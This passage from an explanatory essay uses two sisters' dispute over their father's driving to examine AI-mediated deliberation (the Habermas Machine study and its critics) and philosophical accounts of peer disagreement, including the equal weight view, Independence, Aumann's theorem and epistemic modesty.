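The sisters can't average "he should keep driving" and "he should stop" the way they can average 2 per cent and 10 per cent. For a question like this, a mediator can instead draft a statement both might accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system that does this, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought rational people would reach agreement if they could discuss a question under ideal conditions.

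In a typical session, five people privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings like votes to pick the leading drafts, which the group then ranked. The participants criticized the winning statement in writing, and the system used their criticisms to produce revised versions.

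The researchers ran experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Group members preferred the system's statements to those written by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were other participants rather than professionals, with some training and the promise of a bonus.

The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on each side, and this difference rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five split three to two, one person joining the majority raises it from 20 to 60. An average rise of eight points is therefore equivalent to one person joining the majority in one out of every five such discussions.

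In a separate set of groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change. But they did not talk to one another, so this doesn't show the system works better than a conversation. Views also moved closer together when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that much of the benefit may come from any mediator who hears each person privately. People gave their final views immediately after the session, so the study doesn't show whether the agreement lasted.

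Later work has mostly questioned what such a system should aim for. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes two criticisms from 2025. Volpe argued that designing a system to maximize consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argued that designers build in their own idea of good deliberation when they choose what the system maximizes and how it combines opinions.

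The original study partly answers Volpe, because a group statement can record a disagreement. The sisters might both accept the statement "Dad's independence matters, but we disagree about how much risk it justifies." They would then understand each other better but still have to decide about the car.

Palomo Hernández's point is harder to avoid. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), explains that a designer could deliberately give a minority more influence by changing the voting rule. Someone has to choose that rule, and people who distrust each other may not agree on it.

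People may also be reluctant to use such systems. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in a discussion if AI would help run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Those who do take part may like the system without benefiting from it. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) cites earlier research in which users' satisfaction was a poor guide to how well they reasoned or performed, and AI moderators did not reliably improve groups' performance.

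When people deal privately with a machine, they also don't meet one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion. Tessler and his colleagues accept that their participants missed the chance to get to know one another. The voters in Dallas did meet and came to feel warmer towards the other party, but nobody has shown that approving a well-drafted paragraph has the same effect.

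### Which procedures have better evidence

The evidence is better for procedures that improve what a group produces than for those that make its members humbler. Delphi has done better than other methods in most comparisons, and it is the only procedure here whose accuracy researchers have repeatedly compared with that of ordinary discussion. In a small randomized experiment, listing weaknesses helped pairs settle and save money. The Habermas Machine increased agreement in several large samples, but a group can agree on something false or unwise.

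None of these procedures required people to stop thinking themselves the more reasonable party, and the studies mostly did not measure whether they had. The lesson about naive realism comes closest to changing that belief, but the evidence is hawkish participants' own reports of their openness. Having people judge themselves and another person together improved their opinion of the other person, which could still make a quarrel less bitter.

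Anna and Ruth can therefore try to do better without first settling which of them is biased. Before the next phone call, each could write down the weakest points in her own case and her estimate of the risk. They could then exchange estimates, ask each other for reasons, and separately write down new estimates before discussing what to do about the car.

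## Whether knowing about the bias requires a person to give way

Anna might read all this research and still think Ruth is the less reasonable sister. She would know that people in a disagreement usually think the other person is less reasonable, and that when both think so, at least one is wrong. If she knew nothing else, she should give herself at most a 50 per cent chance of being the more reasonable one. But she also has reasons for thinking their father is safe, and philosophers disagree about whether she may use those reasons to decide which sister to trust.

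Philosophers usually discuss the question for *epistemic peers*, people who are about equally well informed and equally good at judging the matter. *Conciliatory* views require a person to move her opinion a good deal towards that of a peer who disagrees with her, while *steadfast* views often allow her to keep it.

### Two people watching a race

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines you and a friend watching a horse race. You are confident that Horse A won, and your friend is equally confident that Horse B did. Before the race, you thought that if the two of you disagreed, each of you would be equally likely to be wrong. Elga argues that you should now think there is a 50 per cent chance that you are right.

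Suppose instead that you could be 70 per cent confident of your own answer every time you disagreed. After ten disagreements, if the races are independent, you would be 85 per cent sure that you had been right more often than your friend. After a hundred you would be practically certain, without learning any of the results. You would have decided that you were the better judge just by comparing her answers with yours and assuming that most of the mistakes were hers. Elga thinks this is absurd, even if you really are the better judge.

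Elga's *equal weight view* doesn't always require people to split the difference. He argues that your confidence that you are right should match the chance you would have given yourself before considering the question, based only on the circumstances of the disagreement. If you knew that your friend thinks badly in hot weather, for example, you might have given yourself an 80 per cent chance of being right in a disagreement on a hot day. When you then disagree on a hot day, you can be 80 per cent confident that you are right.

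One objection is that this would leave people with hardly any opinions about politics or morality, since intelligent people disagree about most political and moral questions. Elga replies that people rarely count their political opponents as peers. In his example, two friends disagree about abortion and about related questions, such as whether people have souls and when doctors may withhold treatment. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of the related questions, so each expects the other to be wrong about abortion too.

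This reply lets people keep their opinions, but it also lets them judge opponents by how far they agree on nearby questions. That is how someone with a slightly mistaken outlook comes to trust people who share the mistake. However, Elga says that when a disagreement is less deep, people should give way far more than they usually do. Anna and Ruth agree about most things, so he would probably expect both of them to give way.

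### Grounds that don't depend on the dispute

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen defends a principle he calls *Independence*. Under this principle, when Anna decides how much Ruth's opinion should count, she should not rely on the reasoning behind her own opinion. Otherwise she would be arguing in a circle, and anyone could dismiss any number of experts in the same way.

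In Christensen's main example, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. They have equally good records at this, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Most philosophers agree that each should become much less confident.

People often feel differently if the first friend has checked her answer several times on paper and with a calculator, even if the second says she has done the same. Christensen thinks Independence allows for this. Two people who had checked so carefully would almost never disagree, so something odd must have happened. One of them may be joking, drunk or not paying attention. The first friend can rule out most of these for herself, but not for the other. She could have reasoned this way before she saw the bill, so her reasoning doesn't depend on her answer.

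Christensen also considers a stranger who disagrees with you about everything. He compares the two of you to people with different almanacs, of which 99 per cent are 98 per cent accurate and 1 per cent are almost always wrong. You have good reason to believe that yours is one of the accurate ones. If you are certain of this, and both almanacs answer yes-or-no questions, your confidence in your almanac's first answer should change like this:

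| Answers compared, all of them different | Confidence in your first answer |
|---|---|
| None | 98 per cent |
| One | 60 per cent |
| Two | 93 per cent |
| Three | 99.7 per cent |

One disagreement could easily come from an ordinary error in either book, but three in a row almost certainly mean that one of the books is worthless, and you know that it isn't yours. Repeated disagreement can therefore be a good reason to hold firm, but only if you already had better grounds for trusting your own source. If you knew nothing to set either book apart, your confidence would stay at 50 per cent however often they disagreed.

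Because of the bias blind spot, most people think their own judgment is more reliable than that of the people they disagree with. If Anna has no better evidence that her judgment is more reliable than Ruth has for hers, she can't learn from a long series of disagreements which of them is biased.

Independence faces a problem when two people disagree about nearly everything. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who says that most people are deluded and only those with foil hats can think clearly. If you set aside everything he disputes, you have almost nothing left with which to show that you are the saner one. Christensen answers that you need to give way only so far as you have good independent reason to think the other person is as reliable as you are. You have no such reason in this man's case, but Anna has plenty in Ruth's. Other philosophers have looked for exceptions to Independence.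 *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents several counterexamples and proposes a revised version.

### Whether the original evidence still counts

Thomas Kelly, whose account explains why opponents look biased, rejects the equal weight view. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) describes two peers with the same evidence about some claim. One is 20 per cent confident of it and the other 80 per cent, and the evidence supports 20. On the equal weight view, they should split the difference and both end at 50. Kelly finds it implausible that the one who read the evidence correctly should have to move as far as the one who misread it.

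He also imagines two peers who are 70 and 90 per cent confident of something that their evidence makes only 30 per cent likely. If they averaged their views, both would be 80 per cent confident. Kelly doubts that two people can make a belief reasonable just by combining their mistakes.

Christensen accepts that these people would still be unreasonable, but thinks this is compatible with a conciliatory view. Someone who misreads the evidence and then averages correctly has responded well to the disagreement but badly to the evidence, which gave her a separate reason to change her mind.

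Kelly thinks that even a person who is right should take other people's opinions into account. Suppose a mathematician proves a famous conjecture, and one colleague after another examines the proof and wrongly declares it unsound. She should become less certain, because she knows that she can make mistakes without noticing. But the proof is still very strong evidence, and one colleague's failure to follow it doesn't cancel that evidence. On Kelly's *total evidence view*, what a person should believe depends on both the original evidence and what her peers think of it. The more peers there are, the more their opinions count.

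This seems right about which beliefs are reasonable, but it gives Anna little help deciding what to do. To work out whether she or Ruth has read the evidence correctly, she has to use the same judgement that Ruth is questioning. Ruth would rely on her own judgement too, and would reach the opposite conclusion.

David Enoch argued in 2010 that Anna can't avoid this. Someone reading two thermometers can treat them alike, but Anna can't treat herself as just another instrument, because she has to use her own judgement even to decide how reliable she and other people are. Much of her evidence about Ruth's reliability is how often Ruth has seemed right to her. When they disagree, Ruth seems to Anna to have made another mistake, so Enoch thinks Anna may trust her a little less.

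Elga meant the race example to show that Anna may not do this. Enoch is right that she has to start from her own point of view, but from there she can see that if she were the one making mistakes, Ruth would look just as unreliable to her. So having to use her own judgement doesn't oblige her to trust it more than Ruth's.

Another problem for the equal weight view, as Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, is that not everyone believes it, so a person who does should become less confident of it. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen joked that he was probably a bit more confident of conciliationism than it allows him to be. This problem makes the view hard to hold with confidence, but doesn't show that it is false. Justin (2025) writes in *More hope for conciliationism* that most of the attention the view has received since its introduction has been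 negative.

### Aumann's theorem

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that, under certain conditions, two people cannot knowingly disagree at all. The conditions are that:

- They began with the same *prior*, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information.
- They revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
- Their current probabilities are *common knowledge*. Each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end.

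The two people may have seen quite different things, and don't have to tell each other what they saw.

Suppose it is common knowledge that Anna puts the risk of an accident at 2 per cent and Ruth puts it at 10. Let *M* stand for everything that is common knowledge between them. Anna could have seen several different things consistent with *M*, but in every case she would put the risk at 2 per cent, since otherwise her figure would not be common knowledge. The probability of an accident given only *M* is a weighted average of her figures in these cases, so it is also 2 per cent. The same reasoning about Ruth gives 10 per cent. If the sisters share a prior, the probability given *M* can't be both, so it can't be common knowledge that they hold these two different figures.

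The figure they agreed on could lie outside the range of their first estimates, as an example from the computer scientist Hal Finney shows. Someone tosses two coins, and both land heads. You see one coin and I see the other. We each say there is a 50 per cent chance that both are heads. If you had seen tails, you would have said zero, so I now know that yours was heads, and you know the same about mine. We both move to 100 per cent, whereas averaging would have left us at 50.

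The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argued in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004) that honest people who share a prior and want the truth should not knowingly disagree. They based this on this theorem and on later extensions that hold under weaker conditions than Aumann's. Real people knowingly disagree constantly, and Cowen and Hanson thought this was largely because each person assumes that he reasons better than others. People criticise this assumption when others make it, so they break their own standards when they make it themselves. Cowen and Hanson concluded that typical disagreements are dishonest in that sense.

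Anna might answer that she and Ruth have different priors, or starting assumptions. Hanson argued in a 2006 paper that this isn't enough. Anna would also have to think that her priors came from a source more likely to lead to the truth than the source of Ruth's. If both sets of priors came from jobs and friends, or by accident of temperament, it is hard to see why she should think so.

Real disputants meet almost none of Aumann's conditions. Anna could learn as much from Ruth's "10 per cent" as he assumes only if she knew what Ruth would have said after every set of experiences Ruth might have had, and nobody can know that. People also round their figures, exaggerate them and forget what they were based on. Each sister would also have to take it for granted that the other is reasoning correctly, but each suspects the other of bias. The theorem doesn't cover disagreements about values, such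 as how much risk their father's independence is worth.

So the theorem doesn't show that Anna and Ruth ought to agree. If they share a prior and still disagree after a long talk, at least one of them is probably reasoning badly, misjudging the other's reasoning or not saying what she thinks, but the theorem doesn't show which sister it is. Cowen and Hanson's stronger charge depends on their explanation of why people disagree. Research on the bias blind spot supports part of that explanation, though some people can have good reason to trust their own judgment over someone else's.

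### What knowing about the bias changes

Christensen has an example that shows how to treat evidence of a bias one can't feel. He imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that makes people bad at algebra without their noticing. In recordings of his earlier sessions, he sees himself heatedly defending obvious mistakes. He now takes a pill that is equally likely to be the drug or a placebo. If he normally gets 90 per cent of problems right, and the drug reduces this to 50, then he should be this confident of his next answer, however clear it seems:

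(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.7

Somebody else working on the same problem can ignore the pill.

Anna is in a similar position. She knows that having a stake in the answer often sways people, and that they don't find the bias when they look for it. So her feeling that she has been fair is weak evidence that she has, and she should be less sure of her judgement.

But Ruth has taken the pill too. Suppose accident records show that 85 per cent of drivers like their father are safe. Anna says he is safe and Ruth says he isn't. Anna at first thinks each of them is right about such questions 80 per cent of the time. Their opinions cancel out, so she should be 85 per cent confident that he is safe. After reading the research, she thinks people like the two of them are right only 65 per cent of the time. Their opinions still cancel out, so she should still be 85 per cent confident.

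If Anna applied the research only to Ruth and kept the figure of 80 per cent for herself, she would be 92 per cent confident. If Ruth did the reverse, she would be 72 per cent confident. Learning about bias can therefore push people further apart if each applies the research only to the other.

So knowing about the bias should make Anna less confident in herself, but it need not weaken her belief that Ruth is biased. It may even strengthen that belief, since it gives Anna reason to think most people are biased. But it does undermine her belief that Ruth is *more* biased than Anna is, and she needs that belief to give Ruth's opinion less weight than her own.

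In his paper on debunking, Ballantyne asks how often people can rationally keep a belief by accusing those who disagree of bias. Anna can do this only if she has evidence against Ruth that doesn't apply equally to herself. Pointing out that Ruth's job makes her fearful isn't enough if Anna would have to do the driving, which could bias her too. Anna would have the evidence she needs if both sisters had given opinions on a dozen older drivers before their professional assessments, and Ruth had been too pessimistic about nine of them while Anna had been right about most. Few people keep such records of their disagreements, so few can make the accusation on good grounds.

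In *Bias*, Kelly suggests that who is actually biased may also matter. He argues that, other things being equal, an unbiased person will generally be in a stronger position to hold firm than a biased one. He also thinks this advantage may grow, because people with accurate views will tend to choose better sources than biased people do.

A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this confuses being reliable with being rational. He imagines a man called Truenorth who has inherited an accurate sense of direction but has no evidence of it. Friends blindfold him, spin him round and ask him to point north, and he gets it right ten times in a row without learning the results. Truenorth is very reliable, but the reviewer thinks that if he is confident he is pointing north, he is no more rational than someone who has made a lucky guess.

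Philosophers who think that reliability is enough for knowledge will not accept this. But even if Kelly is right, his claim can't help the sisters settle their dispute. Anna and Ruth could each agree that the unbiased person may hold firm, and each conclude that she herself may do so.

### Disagreement that accuses nobody

Thoughtful people can disagree for reasons other than bias. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls listed several ordinary difficulties, which he called the *burdens of judgement*, that lead reasonable people to different conclusions. The evidence may be complex and point both ways. People may agree about what matters but not about how much each thing matters. Concepts may be vague, so people have to interpret them in hard cases. People also weigh evidence and values in the light of their whole experience, which differs from person to person. Many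 questions have good considerations on both sides that are hard to compare.

All of these apply to the sisters. A clean eye test and a scraped gatepost are conflicting evidence, "safe" has no exact meaning, and Anna and Ruth value their father's independence differently. Either sister could explain the whole disagreement without finding fault with the other, which the third tenet of naive realism rules out.

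One of the burdens of judgement is close to what people call bias. Ruth's years on the trauma ward appear in both explanations. But if Anna thinks of those years as a burden of judgement, she has to remember that her own weekly drives have shaped her view in the same way.

Rawls, who was mainly concerned with politics, thought that people who accept the burdens of judgement will not use the power of the state to force their own religion or philosophy on others, but he didn't think they had to give up believing it. Whether they may remain as confident as before depends partly on whether the *uniqueness thesis* is true, that is, whether any body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence in a claim. Kelly thinks it is false. If I am 70 per cent confident of something and you are slightly less so, we may both be reasonable and know it, in which case neither of us has to adjust. This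 is plausible for small differences, but less so for larger ones, such as estimates of 2 per cent and 10 per cent for the risk of an accident, based on the same evidence.

### Modesty in practice

In 2017 Gregory Lewis, a doctor then researching biological risks, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, took opposite sides on how much people should defer to others in everyday life.

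Lewis defended a strong form of *epistemic modesty*. He thought a person should give her own conviction no more weight than that of any one of her peers. On most questions, she should find the relevant experts, believe what they agree on, and have little confidence in any answer if they disagree.

Lewis imagined two people who are equally good at identifying trees and disagree about whether one is an oak. One is 80 per cent sure that it is, and the other 40. An outsider who knew only this would say 60 per cent, and if the same pair disagreed about thousands of trees, the outsider would do better by averaging their estimates than by always leaning towards one person's. Lewis argued that each of the two should believe what the outsider does. If the first person then moves back towards 80 because the shape of the leaves seems so convincing, he counts the leaves twice, since they were already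 his reason for saying 80.

Lewis asked people who dismiss experts as biased how they themselves were any better. If political loyalties distort economists' judgement, they probably distort amateurs' judgement too, and economists still know more about economics.

Yudkowsky replied that modest people ignore too much of what they know about themselves. A person who thinks her reasoning is good belongs to a group that includes many cranks, but she may also know that she differs from them. Similarly, people spend about a third of their lives asleep, and dreamers often believe they are awake, but that doesn't mean you should think there is a one-in-three chance that you are dreaming now. A crank could misuse this argument, but Yudkowsky thought that people could misuse any rule of reasoning. He also asked why modest people who don't believe in God aren't persuaded by the majority who do.

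Lewis would give more weight to people who are better informed and have reached their opinions independently. But he accepted that deciding who these people are can require much of the personal judgement that modesty is supposed to replace.

Yudkowsky's general point is sound, because a person should use all the evidence she has. But the comparison with dreaming is too favorable to people who think themselves unbiased, because being awake usually feels different from dreaming, while thinking fairly doesn't reliably feel different from thinking unfairly. Yudkowsky also mentioned his practice in avoiding bias as evidence that he differed from other people, but this evidence is weaker than it may seem. The effects of such training can fade, and in several studies good reasoners had blind spots at least as large as other people's.

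A record of past judgements is better evidence. Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments have identified people who predict events more accurately than others year after year, and who have good reason to trust themselves over most people. Yudkowsky described learning from such a record. He once spent about two months writing a lesson on how to avoid a common error, although a colleague thought they should improvise one and see what happened. Unlike the friends at Elga's race, he found out who was right, because the lesson failed. He concluded that he was no better than his colleague at telling which of them was thinking more clearly, and became more reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons.

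Deferring to others before speaking can also harm a group. Suppose the sisters' aunt puts the risk of an accident at 12 per cent. The average of 2, 10 and 12 is 8. But if Ruth has already met Anna halfway and tells the family 6, the average is 6.7, because Anna's opinion has counted one and a half times and Ruth's only half. In a larger group, people could defer to a consensus made up mostly of people who have also deferred. And if everyone waited for the experts, nobody would look for evidence that might show that the experts are wrong, so the group would lose the benefits of dividing the work of inquiry.

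Lewis's solution was for people to keep two estimates. One is a person's own impression, or how likely something seems from the evidence she has examined. The other is her all-things-considered belief, which also accounts for what other people think. She should usually act on her all-things-considered belief but tell others her impression, so that they can combine it with their own without counting anyone's opinion twice. Lewis quoted the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own views on economic policy but thinks that if he became dictator, he should follow the consensus of his profession.

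Anna could tell the family doctor that her impression is 2 per cent, and use 6 per cent when she decides whether to get into the car. This lets her argue for her view without claiming to be the more reasonable sister. Lewis admitted that this approach may be harder to keep up for years, because people may not work hard on an idea they think is probably wrong.
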